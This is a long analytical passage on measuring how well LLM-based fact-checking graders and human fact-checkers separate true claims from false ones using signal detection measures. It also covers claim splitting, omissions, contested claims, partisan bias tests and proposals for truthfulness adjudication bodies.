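| **Ten single facts** | 8 | 2 | 50% | 12.5% | 80% | 80% |
| **Ten facts and five trivial ones** | 13 | 2 | 50% | 7.7% | 87% | 87% |

When the answer is split into whole sentences, the grader gets full credit for rejecting the last sentence, although it noticed only one of the two errors in it. When the answer is split into single facts, the grader accepts one false fact and rejects one true one, so these mistakes cancel out and the score is exactly right. Counting trivial claims, such as "Marie Curie was born", lowers F and raises the score even though the answer and the grader stay the same.

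Mistakes in splitting can also look like mistakes in grading. If the splitter writes "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1903", the grader will rightly reject the claim, but the rejection counts as a false alarm if the human label belongs to the original sentence. A splitter can also correct an error by accident, such as by writing "Chemistry" where the original has "Medicine". The grader then accepts a true claim, and this counts as a miss. *DecMetrics* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a changed date of birth makes a wrong answer look accurate.

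Obvious mistakes in splitting answers into claims seem fairly rare. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims and found one that misstated the answer and 13 that lacked necessary context. *VetScore* (2026) found faults in 11 of 120 splits of veterinary answers, and correcting them barely changed the scores.

Some systems omit claims more often. *VeriFastScore* (2025) presents a model that splits an answer into claims and grades them in one step. In the paper's check of 21 answers, the model omitted claims in about 29% of them, and in half of those it listed claims only from the last few sentences. An error in the omitted part isn't graded, so H can look high even when the model has missed most of the answer's errors.

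### What the comparisons with human raters showed

Min and colleagues reported that an automatic version of FActScore had an error rate below 2%. They measured error as the difference between the automatic and human scores for a whole model, so misses and false alarms could cancel out. By this measure, labeling facts at random had an error rate of only 7.5% for InstructGPT and 8.3% for ChatGPT, because both models' human scores were near 50%.

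The figure also used the best automatic method for each model. One method came within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT but was 9.9 points off for PerplexityAI, which used a search engine. Using ChatGPT as the grader made the labels for individual facts more accurate but sometimes made the total less accurate, because most of its errors were misses.

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's labels with human annotators' labels for about 16,000 of FActScore's facts and found that they agreed 72% of the time. They then examined 100 disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76. If SAFE and the annotators were always right when they agreed, SAFE's accuracy would be about 93% and the annotators' at most 79%. But nobody had checked the cases where they agreed, and both could have been wrong in some of them.

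The comparison was also uneven, because the annotators had to use Wikipedia while SAFE could search the web. An annotator who correctly reported that Wikipedia did not support a fact could be judged wrong, and SAFE right, because another website did support it. The result was good evidence that an inexpensive search-based grader could improve on those labels, but it did not show SAFE's miss and false-alarm rates. It also did not test how well SAFE splits text into facts, because people had already split the biographies.

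### Error rates of newer graders

*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested several claim-level graders on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers with human labels. One grader, SAFE, missed 66% of the unsupported claims. The paper reports miss rates but not false-alarm rates. If we know the share of unsupported claims, we can estimate the false-alarm rates from the paper's macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

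The results for the weakest model imply that this share was at most about 17%, and the table assumes 15%. VeriFastScore used a model trained for the task, and all the other systems except EAVer used GPT-4.1.

| Grader | H | Estimated F | Estimated d′ | Match with the human list of claims (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1 without search** | 39% | 4% | 1.5 | 72% |
| **FActScore** | 53% | 17% | 1.0 | 31% |
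| **SAFE** | 34% | 11% | 0.8 | 57% |
| **VeriScore** | 50% | 21% | 0.8 | 47% |
| **VeriFastScore** | 64% | 21% | 1.1 | 46% |
| **EAVer (Qwen3-8B)** | 64% | 11% | 1.6 | 74% |

FActScore and VeriScore caught more unsupported claims than GPT-4.1 did without search, but the estimates suggest they did so by rejecting more claims overall, both supported and unsupported. SAFE had a lower H and a higher F than GPT-4.1 alone. EAVer, which groups related claims and searches only when its confidence is low, appears to be best at separating supported claims from unsupported ones, though its developers ran the test.

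The last column is a reason for caution, because Zheng and colleagues scored only claims whose wording roughly matched a claim on the human list, and many of FActScore's did not. The graders' error rates therefore come from different sets of claims, and a grader could have a lower error rate because its splitter lost the difficult ones.

VeriScore did much better in a different test. It lists only claims that someone could verify and compares each with ten web search results. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, had two people label 300 of its claims using search results and, for biographies, Wikipedia. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims at all. On the 203 claims where the two people gave the same label about web support, the published percentages imply these counts:

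| | VeriScore: unsupported | VeriScore: supported |
|---|---|---|
| **People: unsupported or unclear** | 53 | 4 |
| **People: supported** | 28 | 118 |

H is therefore 93% and F is 19%, which gives a d′ of 2.35 and a criterion of −0.30, a lean toward "false". But Amatya and colleagues had chosen roughly equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, which affects both rates. On ordinary answers, VeriScore rejected 57% of the claims in the untrained model's biographies and 32% of those in the model's answers to general questions. If VeriScore's verdicts are equally reliable on these answers, H and F would be about 96% and 32% for the biographies, and 90% and 15% for the answers to general questions.

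H is probably much higher here because the standard was easier. Graders judged whether search results supported a claim, and unclear cases counted as unsupported, much as they do in VeriScore. The test also left out claims the graders disagreed about, which removed many hard cases.

When Amatya and colleagues checked biography claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the scores of models that wrote full-length answers fell by about 20 points and their ranking changed. The splitter also added noise, since two runs on the same answer produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

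Two graders can also disagree widely about the same claims. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), a study of Reddit's AI search tool, a trained classifier flagged 28.8% of 2,000 claims as unsupported, an LLM judge flagged 11.0%, and both flagged 8.7%. Without human labels, we can't tell how much of the difference came from misses and how much from false alarms.

### Marking errors without a list of claims

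Some graders receive the whole text and mark the passages they think are wrong. We can count the errors they find and the true passages they mark by mistake, but not the correct rejections, because there is no list of the true passages they left unmarked.

Suppose a grader finds 80% of errors and makes one false mark on an error-free answer of 100 words in five sentences. If each sentence is an opportunity for a false alarm, the false-alarm rate F is 1/5 and d′ is 1.68. If each word is an opportunity, F is 1/100 and d′ is 3.17. If each passage of one or more consecutive words is an opportunity, there are 5,050 opportunities, so F is about 0.0002 and d′ is 4.38. The grader's marks are the same in all three cases, so F and d′ have no definite value.

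Measuring whether two graders found the same error requires a rule for what counts as a match. In *MisSpans*, Liu, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had two language experts compare fake news stories with the real stories and mark the false passages. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with F1, which doesn't require counting correct rejections, instead of Cohen's κ. In a check of 30 stories, F1 was 0.70 when the experts had to mark exactly the same words and 0.85 when any overlap was enough. The experts often disagreed about whether to mark one long passage or several short ones, and Liu and colleagues note that either choice could be right.

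*Enoki* (2026) points out that annotators often mark a whole phrase when only a small part of it is wrong. Under exact matching, a grader that marks just the wrong word would then be scored as both missing an error and marking a false one. But accepting any overlap is too generous, because a grader could get credit for finding every error by marking every answer in full. Requiring a minimum overlap, as is common in medical imaging, is a compromise.

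### The free-response ROC

Radiologists have the same problem when they look for an unknown number of tumors in a scan. They use the free-response ROC curve, which replaces F with the average number of false marks per scan. *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS*, a study of abdominal CT scans, describes the method. The vertical axis shows the share of abnormalities found, so it stops at 1, but the horizontal axis has no upper limit because a reader can make any number of false marks.

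For text, each answer takes the place of a scan. Suppose a grader marks passages in ten answers and rates its confidence in each mark. One answer contains six errors, four contain one each, and five contain none.

| Marks counted | Errors found, out of 10 | False marks per answer | Errors found, with answers weighted equally | Error-free answers with any false mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High confidence** | 5 | 0.1 | 17% | 0 of 5 |
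| **High and medium** | 7 | 0.4 | 40% | 1 of 5 |
| **All** | 8 | 1.2 | 60% | 3 of 5 |

The second and third columns give the points on the curve. Including low-confidence marks finds one more error but adds eight false marks across the ten answers. An editor might accept the extra false marks for medical advice but not for film reviews.

The answer with six errors strongly affects these results. At high confidence, the grader finds five errors, all in that answer. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* describes a correction that gives every patient the same total weight. If we apply it here by giving each of the five answers with errors equal weight, the share of errors found falls from 50% to 17%.

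Because the horizontal axis has no upper limit, neither does the area under the curve. Averaging the share of errors found at several fixed rates of false marks gives a single number, as in *The potential of federated learning for self-configuring medical object detection*. *MP2RAGE vs. MPRAGE surface-based morphometry in focal epilepsy* uses the alternative free-response ROC, whose horizontal axis shows the share of error-free cases with any false mark. That share can't exceed 1, so the area under this curve can't either. If straight lines join the points in the example, the area is 0.78, or 0.58 with answers weighted equally. A grader that marked nothing would score 0.50.

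Computing these curves still requires a complete list of the errors in each answer. If the annotators missed an error, a grader's correct detection of it is counted as a false positive.

### Omissions

Graders can't grade a claim or mark a passage that an answer leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. Every claim in the biography could be true, and it would still be badly incomplete. Valjakka and colleagues likewise instructed the human annotators in their quiz study not to count an incomplete answer as a hallucination unless it also contained something false.

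A score based only on the claims an answer contains can reward models for writing less. In Amatya and colleagues' comparison, the model with the highest share of supported claims in biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims per answer, while the untrained model averaged 12.

Some developers therefore also give credit for the number of supported claims, up to a target. But a model can reach the target with irrelevant claims while leaving out the right facts. When asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, one model said it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. It scored 0.93 for factuality, out of a maximum of about 1.

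In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, who works for a company that evaluates AI systems, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how well LLM judges detect omissions in notes of medical consultations. The researchers removed, added or altered one fact in a correct note, then gave the judges the flawed note and a transcript of the consultation. Eight versions of the judge gave the flawed note a worse score than the correct one 79–94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when one had been removed. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 50%.

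Telling the judge to look for missing information mostly lowered its threshold for flagging notes. When asked only whether a note was faithful to the transcript, a judge that answered yes or no flagged 10% of notes with omissions and 9% of complete ones. When also asked whether the note was complete, it flagged 40% and 32%. Its d′ rose only from 0.04 to 0.23.

Turning the omission into a list of claims worked better. The judge first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each was in the note. Fox and colleagues tried this with a series of separate calls to the model and with one long prompt:

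| Method | Notes with omissions flagged (H) | Complete notes flagged (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate calls** | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.24 | 1.31 |
| **One prompt** | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.20 | 0.94 |

The methods seem to discriminate about equally well, and the single prompt catches more omissions because its threshold is lower. But the false-alarm rates are based on about three and seven false alarms in 112 complete notes, so the comparison of d′ is rough. Both methods missed most omissions, especially when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

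This approach needs a source that shows what the answer should contain, such as the transcript of a consultation. A question like "What caused the First World War?" has no complete list of facts to include. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) adds that a flat list of yes-or-no checks can't capture the order, grouping or coverage of an answer.

### True statements that mislead together

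A writer can also mislead by choosing or arranging true statements. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, took summaries of books and television episodes, changed the order of events and had a language model write each new sequence as a continuous story. In their example, Mike was violent, Amy left him and she later went out with John. In the altered version, her outing with John appears to provoke the violence, which wrongly shifts the blame to Amy even though each event did happen.

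FActScore, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, scored an AUC of 0.505 at telling the true summaries from the altered ones, which is no better than guessing. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.642 when it compared the whole summary with the source. Splitting each summary into separate claims had removed the information about order that the grader needed. A grader that also checked the order of events did better than the other claim-level methods, but that check wouldn't catch a writer who left out the violence.

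### Scoring claims or whole answers

Whole-answer grading can account for order and omissions, but it gives less information about where the errors are. It also needs a rule for answers that are mostly right. The strictest rule rejects the whole if any part is wrong, and Huang and colleagues apply this rule to sentences.

Under that rule, a claim-level grader's false alarms add up over a long answer. Suppose an answer has 30 claims and a grader's mistakes on them are independent. Grader B, with an H of 0.62 and an F of 0.02, would reject 45% of entirely true answers (1 − 0.98³⁰) and 79% of answers with one false claim. Its d′ would be 0.92 for whole answers, compared with 2.36 for single claims. Grader A, with an F of 0.20, would reject 99.9% of entirely true answers.

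People also find larger units hard to judge. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), annotators checked sections of medical answers without having to agree on what counted as one claim. They disagreed about 23% of the sections that contained claims. They agreed that there was an error in only six sections, so nearly every reported error was disputed.

A score that counts every claim equally can also overstate how well a grader judges the claims that answer the user's question. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question. All six models judged these claims less accurately than the supplementary ones, by 4 to 12 percentage points, although the difference was statistically significant for only three models. Developers can report H and F separately for the claims that answer the question, if they have enough of these claims to estimate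 both rates.

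## Claims with no agreed truth value

To calculate d′, someone has to sort the claims into true and false without relying on the grader. That is easy for "Canberra is the capital of Australia", but much harder for "The new tax is unfair" or "Raising the minimum wage reduces employment". Researchers can still label such claims and calculate d′, but the result then depends on the opinions of whoever labeled them.

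### Unknown, or neither true nor false

Claims can lack an agreed truth value for several reasons:

| Problem | Example | Is it true or false? |
|---|---|---|
| **Ambiguous wording** | "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" | True of its height, false of its volume |
| **Vague term** | "The meeting started around 2pm", when it started at 2:20 | Perhaps neither |
| **Missing evidence** | "There is life outside the Solar System" | One or the other, but nobody knows which |
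| **Prediction** | "It will rain in Oslo a year from today" | Nobody knows yet |
| **Value judgment** | "The new tax is unfair" | Depends on what one considers fair, and philosophers disagree about whether any answer is correct |
| **Expert dispute** | "Raising the minimum wage reduces employment" | Probably one or the other, once someone specifies the place, the period and the size of the rise |

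*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which proposes truthfulness standards for AI systems, discusses most of these kinds of cases. Many real claims have more than one problem. The minimum-wage claim, for example, is both vague and disputed.

If a claim is true or false but nobody knows which, a grader's label for it is still right or wrong, so we can put limits on d′. Suppose Grader A labels 90 false claims and 90 true ones with its usual rates (H = 0.80, F = 0.20), plus 20 claims whose truth is unknown. The grader calls 10 of the 20 false and 10 true. If all 20 labels are right, d′ over the whole set is 1.83, and if all 20 are wrong, it is 1.17. Later evidence could narrow that range. If the 20 claims are neither true nor false, they have no right labels for later evidence to reveal, and d′ applies only to the other 180.

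### When an opinion stands in for the truth

Researchers often use a majority vote or a fact-checker's verdict as the label. The resulting d′ measures agreement with that source.

Suppose two equally qualified panels of economists assess the same 200 claims about economic policy. Panel 1 labels 100 false and 100 true, and Panel 2 disagrees with 20 labels in each group. A grader rejects 90% of the claims that Panel 1 calls false and 10% of those it calls true, which gives a d′ of 2.56. If the grader's disagreements with Panel 1 are unrelated to Panel 2's, then against Panel 2's labels the grader's H is 0.74, its F is 0.26 and its d′ is 1.29. The arithmetic is the same as for wrong labels on settled claims, but here nobody knows which panel is wrong, or whether either is, so no correction can recover a "real" d′.

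A grader can also earn a high d′ on such labels without any ability to tell truth from falsehood. Velden and Clark (1979), in *Reduction of rating scale data by means of signal detection theory*, warned psychologists about a similar problem with subjective ratings. They considered people who rate pictures, for example of homicide victims, as high or low in aversiveness. In an ordinary detection experiment, the observer has only a sensation to go on, so the same threshold applies whatever caused it. Someone rating pictures can see which picture it is and use a different threshold for each. If the thresholds for the first and second pictures are k₁ and k₂, the usual formula gives

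measured d′ = real d′ + (k₁ − k₂),

so a difference in thresholds looks like a difference between the pictures.

A grader of political claims can likewise see which party a claim favors. Suppose claims favoring Party X and claims favoring Party Y have equally strong evidence on average, but a grader rejects 70% of the pro-X claims and 30% of the pro-Y claims. If the labels come from a source that calls all pro-X claims false and all pro-Y claims true, the grader's d′ is 1.05 only because the grader shares the source's preference for Party Y.

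Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024) argue in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation* that how discerning people appear in misinformation research depends partly on whether their biases match those of whoever labeled the claims. They recommend describing claims by what researchers know about them, such as "disputed by fact-checkers". That seems sensible, but they also argue that nobody would believe an unambiguously false claim, which doesn't follow, since plenty of people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Pfänder and Altay say their findings about news headlines probably apply only to false news that fact-checkers have labeled.

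### Whether fact-checkers agree

Fact-checkers disagree often enough that it matters which one supplies the labels. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found that only about one statement in ten had a verdict from both. The two agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in the "Half True" to "Mostly False" range. A 2017 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Checking how fact-checkers check?*, quotes an earlier draft of the paper that put Cohen's κ at 0.52 for the claims both had checked.

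Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, reached a more favorable conclusion from Donald Trump's statements during his first term. Of the 513 statements that PolitiFact rated half true or worse, 77.4% also appeared in the *Post*'s database of false or misleading statements, compared with only one of the 64 that PolitiFact rated true or mostly true. But the two outlets' grades for how deceptive a statement was correlated at just 0.45.

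If we treat PolitiFact's ratings as the truth and an entry in the *Post*'s database as the label "false", the *Post* has an H of 0.77, an F of 0.016 and a d′ of about 2.9. However, the database left out both statements the *Post* had judged true and statements it had never checked, so the d′ reflects which statements the *Post* chose to check as well as how it judged them. Markowitz and colleagues also rechecked ten statements without looking at published fact-checks. All four of them agreed on eight. On each of the other two, one of them suspected that the statement was false but found the evidence too ambiguous to say so.

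The highest reported agreement comes from Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*. Snopes and PolitiFact gave identical ratings to 69.6% of the 749 claims the researchers found that both websites had checked. Merging "mostly false" with "false" and "mostly true" with "true" raised agreement only to 74.2%. The researchers read the 228 pairs whose ratings originally differed and attributed most of the differences to the rating scales (98 pairs), a different focus (59) or slightly different claims (57). They found only one real contradiction.

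In one pair, Snopes gave a "False" rating to a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay raise. PolitiFact rated a nearly identical claim "Mostly False" because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. PolitiFact's explanation is reasonable, but it is lost when a developer uses only the ratings as ground truth. Even with the merged categories, the label for about a quarter of these claims would depend on which website the developer chose.

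Researchers have an older dispute about whether agreement between fact-checkers is evidence of their accuracy. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, objected that fact-checkers rate a statement containing several facts as if it contained only one, and rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the predicted events. Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler's sample included organizations that don't check facts regularly or consistently, so it had the kind of selection problem they criticized. She also defended fact-checkers' accuracy by citing their agreement with one another. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, answered that shared political bias could explain this agreement just as easily.

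Uscinski is right that agreement alone can't settle the matter, but shared bias is a less plausible explanation for agreement when anyone can look up the answer, as with congressional salaries. His objection is stronger for forecasts and for claims about what causes economic or social change. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which three fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the national debt. Suomalainen, Nykänen and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Checking in Journalism*, also count causal relations among three deep-rooted problems for fact-checking, though they think fact-checkers can address them.

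### Rewriting the claim or judging its support

The simplest way to fix an ambiguous claim is to rewrite it. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain" could become "Mount Everest is the highest mountain above sea level", which is true. Rewriting takes care, because "tallest" would still be ambiguous. Mauna Kea in Hawaii is taller than Everest when measured from its base on the sea floor.

But the model didn't write the new version, and some readers may have understood the original differently. Evans and colleagues suggest weighting each interpretation by how likely a listener is to adopt it. If two-thirds of listeners think "biggest" refers to height and one-third think it refers to volume, the claim gets an accuracy score of 0.67. That score describes the claim fairly but doesn't put it in either of the two classes that d′ requires. A researcher would have to choose a cut-off, and a different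 cut-off could reverse the label.

When experts disagree about a claim, a grader can instead judge whether the stated evidence supports it. For example, a grader can check the claim "Employment fell in the cited study after the minimum wage rose" even if economists disagree about minimum wages in general. H and F keep their usual meaning but apply to this narrower question. A model that cited only the studies on one side could get a perfect score and still mislead readers. Evans and colleagues recognize this risk and hope that users will reduce it by asking follow-up questions.

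### Adding a third label

Another option is to let both the ground truth and the grader say "unsettled". Here are hypothetical results for 300 claims:

| | Grader says "false" | Grader says "unsettled" | Grader says "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100 false claims** | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| **100 unsettled claims** | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| **100 true claims** | 10 | 20 | 70 |

The true and false claims still give a d′ of 1.81, whether or not "unsettled" counts as a rejection. If only "false" counts, H is 0.70 and F is 0.10. If "unsettled" counts too, H is 0.90 and F is 0.30. The middle row shows that the grader gives a definite verdict on half of the claims with no agreed truth value, which a two-label test would miss.

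The weakness of the "unsettled" label is that a grader can use it either because experts disagree or because it can't tell whether the claim is true. The second use describes the grader rather than the claim, and it explains why this grader called 40 settled claims unsettled. Separate labels for "experts disagree" and "I can't tell" would help. Without them, a grader could appear suitably cautious about contested claims just by choosing "unsettled" whenever a question was hard.

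### Keeping the spread of opinion

When experts disagree about a claim, researchers can use the share who call it false as its label, rather than the majority verdict. If 60% of experts call a claim false, its label is 0.60. A grader that gives the claim a 60% chance of being false then has no error, while one that gives it 100% has a squared error of 0.16. The second grader would score better against the majority label.

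Estimating the percentage of experts who accept a claim requires asking many of them. If the true figure is 60%, an estimate from five experts has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and one from 50 experts still has a standard error of 7. The label also describes opinion rather than truth. In 1930, most geologists rejected continental drift, so a grader that tracked expert opinion perfectly would have called it false.

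Percentages can also hide why people disagree. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish between asking raters for one answer and asking for every answer they consider reasonable. Two claims can each split raters evenly for different reasons:

| What raters think | Share who answer "false" if they must choose | Share who consider "false" reasonable |
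|---|---|---|
| **Half accept only "true", half only "false"** | 50% | 50% |
| **Everyone accepts both and picks at random** | 50% | 100% |

Guerdan and colleagues proved that, even if raters make no mistakes, their single choices can't reveal these underlying views unless there is an option for every combination of reasonable answers. For a true-or-false question, that means adding an "either" option. In their simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing an LLM judge as three ratings without it.

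They also tested five models, now out of date, as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The original raters had not been able to say that two answers were reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues therefore had to assume what share of those who did not call a comment toxic would have accepted "toxic" as reasonable too. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept that label. The table gives the share of comments on which each judge made the right decision by this standard:

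| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 61% | 6% |
| **10%** | 66% | 26% |
| **20%** | 68% | 52% |
| **30%** | 55% | 84% |
| **40%** | 42% | 100% |

Choosing the judge that agreed best with the most common human answer would always have selected Claude. The paper's headline result is that Claude scored 34% below Mistral Small at an assumed share of 30%. But raising the assumed share makes more comments count as toxic, so one would expect scores like Mistral Small's from a judge that called every comment toxic. Mistral Small may therefore have been a poor judge that happened to suit one assumption. The safer conclusion is that the choice of judge can depend on views the raters had no way to express.

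### Estimating a group's shared answer

Anthropologists often want to know what a group believes when they have no answer key. In 1986, Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder published cultural consensus theory, which estimates the group's answers and each member's knowledge of them at the same time. In its simplest form, member i knows the group's answer to a share Dᵢ of the questions and guesses the rest at random. For true-or-false questions, two members then give the same answer with probability

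½(1 + D₁D₂).

Suppose the first and second members match on 74% of questions, the first and third on 70%, and the second and third on 65%. The products of each pair's D values are then 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Solving the three equations gives D₁ = 0.80, D₂ = 0.60 and D₃ = 0.50. To estimate the group's answer to each question, the model gives more weight to members with a higher D. Here the second and third members together would narrowly outvote the first.

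This is close to Dawid and Skene's method for estimating graders' error rates without ground truth, but D measures how well someone knows the group's answer rather than the truth. In a group that mostly believes bats are blind, a member who knows they can see gets a low D.

The model also assumes that the group has a single set of answers. Analysts usually check this by testing whether one factor explains most of the agreement between members. The check may well fail for contested political claims, because people divide into camps. An analyst can then estimate each camp's answers separately and report how well a grader agrees with each camp, as with the two panels of economists. These agreement scores would not show which camp is correct.

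### Waiting for predictions to come true

Most predictions can eventually be labeled true or false, provided that someone defined in advance what would count as their coming true. Even then, a grader that judged the evidence well may score poorly against those labels. Suppose 100 predictions each had a 90% chance of coming true, and ten failed. A grader that knew the exact chances would have accepted all 100, so its H on the ten failures would be 0. Its d′ would be no better than guessing, because the evidence for the ten failures was as good as the evidence for the other 90.

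Calibration is a better measure than accuracy for predictions. If a grader gives each prediction a 10% chance of being false and 10% of them turn out false, the grader is perfectly calibrated. Waiting for outcomes favors predictions about next week over predictions about the next decade, so a test built this way may be a poor measure of how well a grader judges long-range claims.

### Leaving the claim out

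An opinion piece from AEI, an American think tank, argues that fact-checkers should grade only claims they can test objectively. They could check what the government reports as the budget surplus, for example, but not whether Trump's statements about it are "hollow".

For value judgments, this seems right. The danger is that researchers will exclude claims because people disagree about them, when some of those claims are only difficult. In the following example, annotators disagreed about 40 of 200 claims, and later evidence showed that half of the 40 were false and half true. Grader A is no better than chance on the 40, while another grader, E, does fairly well on them:

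| | H and F on 160 undisputed claims | H and F on 40 disputed claims | d′ on all 200 | d′ without the disputed claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader A** | 87.5%, 12.5% | 50%, 50% | 1.68 | 2.30 |
| **Grader E** | 85%, 15% | 70%, 30% | 1.83 | 2.07 |

Leaving out the disputed claims raises both scores and reverses the ranking, so a developer who wanted help with difficult claims would choose the wrong grader. Researchers who exclude claims should therefore report how many they removed and why, and keep claims with missing evidence in case someone settles them later.

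### Testing consistency without knowing the truth

A grader's labels for contested claims mean little if they change from one run to the next. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes LLM judges that rated the same response ten times. One rating in five, and often more, differed from the judge's most frequent rating. The judges rated quality at a temperature setting that allows some randomness, so truth labels may vary less.

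A developer can test a judge's sensitivity to wording by comparing how often its labels change when claims are repeated verbatim and when they are paraphrased. If 10% of labels change after repetition and 15% after paraphrasing, rewording probably accounts for the extra five points. People should first check that each paraphrase means the same thing as the original claim.

Pairing each claim with its exact denial allows a stronger test. If a claim is either true or false, then exactly one of the pair is false, even if nobody knows which, so half of the set is false. A grader labels (H + F)/2 of the set "false", which under the equal-variance model is 50% only if the criterion c is zero. A grader that labels 40% of the set "false" is biased toward "true". Its c would be 0.25 if it can't discriminate at all, or 0.36 if it has Grader A's d′.

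This test doesn't work for claims that are neither true nor false. It also works poorly if the word "not" confuses the grader.

### Testing whether a grader is even-handed

Signal detection measures can also test whether a grader uses the same threshold for both sides of a dispute. Gawronski, Ng and Luke tested people this way in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*. Like Batailler and colleagues, they found that people had a lower threshold for accepting claims that suited their own politics.

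A developer can run the same test on an LLM judge with settled claims, using 100 false and 100 true ones that favor each party:

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claims favoring Party X** | 71% | 13% | 1.68 | 0.29 |
| **Claims favoring Party Y** | 87% | 29% | 1.68 | −0.29 |

The judge discriminates equally well for both parties but is more inclined to reject claims that favor Y. The gap in c is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A difference between the two sets of claims is harder to rule out, because c also falls when claims sound stranger.

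Comparing only the share of claims rejected would be worse. Suppose 30% of X's claims and 10% of Y's are false. Using the same threshold for both, Grader A would reject 38% of X's claims and 26% of Y's. A grader that rejected equal shares of X's and Y's claims would have to judge Y's more harshly.

A developer can test whether a judge favors one party on contested claims by swapping the parties' names while keeping the claim and evidence the same. If the judge rejects 55% of the claims with X's name and 40% with Y's, the names have moved its threshold by about 0.38 standard deviations, assuming they don't affect the evidence. This assumption is easiest to defend for invented events, because a real party's record can be legitimate evidence about what it did. The test doesn't require truth labels, but a judge could pass it and still be wrong about every claim.

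### Standards and bodies for disputed claims

Evans and colleagues propose a standard that doesn't require settling every dispute. They want AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognized as such. Under this standard, a system could not flatly assert that a high minimum wage has no effect on employment. It could say that the effect seems small in most places, if it added that many people disagree. It could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it added that almost every scientist disagrees.

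The grader then has to judge whether a statement is more confident than the evidence justifies. This is often easier than judging whether the statement is true, but someone still has to decide how much confidence the evidence justifies. Evans and colleagues treat a question as settled if the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly agree on the answer. In a political dispute, the two sides may also disagree about who has investigated thoroughly.

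Certification bodies would use the standard to test AI systems before release, and adjudication bodies would use it to rule on individual challenged statements. An adjudicator would hear evidence from the system's developer, publish its reasoning in at least some cases and treat many rulings as provisional. Full investigations might use expert panels or juries, so routine cases would go to cheaper automated checks that predict what a full investigation would find. The d′ of such a check would measure how well it predicted the adjudicator's rulings, including any mistaken ones.

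The most serious objection, which Evans and colleagues raise themselves, is that whoever controlled these bodies could use them for censorship or propaganda. Politicians might appoint sympathetic judges, and later rulings or AI systems trained on earlier rulings might preserve the bias for years. Even honest adjudicators could make it harder to correct a mistaken consensus. Evans and colleagues would therefore let AI systems express almost any view with suitable caveats, and would base rulings on evidence instead of precedent. They also suggest having several bodies so that no one group decides what counts as true, but admit that this makes it more likely that someone will gain control of at least one.

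Users may stop reading caveats if every answer contains several, and a skilled system might mislead people with statements that are all properly hedged. Evans and colleagues suggest requiring systems to state the consensus view whenever they contradict it, which would help only where there is a consensus.

Adjudicators also need to understand a subject at least as well as the systems they judge. It is no longer safe to assume, as Evans and colleagues could in 2021, that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost every question. An adjudicator that rejects every claim it can't verify will deprive users of some correct answers, while one that accepts such claims allows the system to lie. Evans and colleagues suggest using trusted AI systems to check the others, but people would first need a way to establish that the trusted systems are truthful on questions no human can answer.
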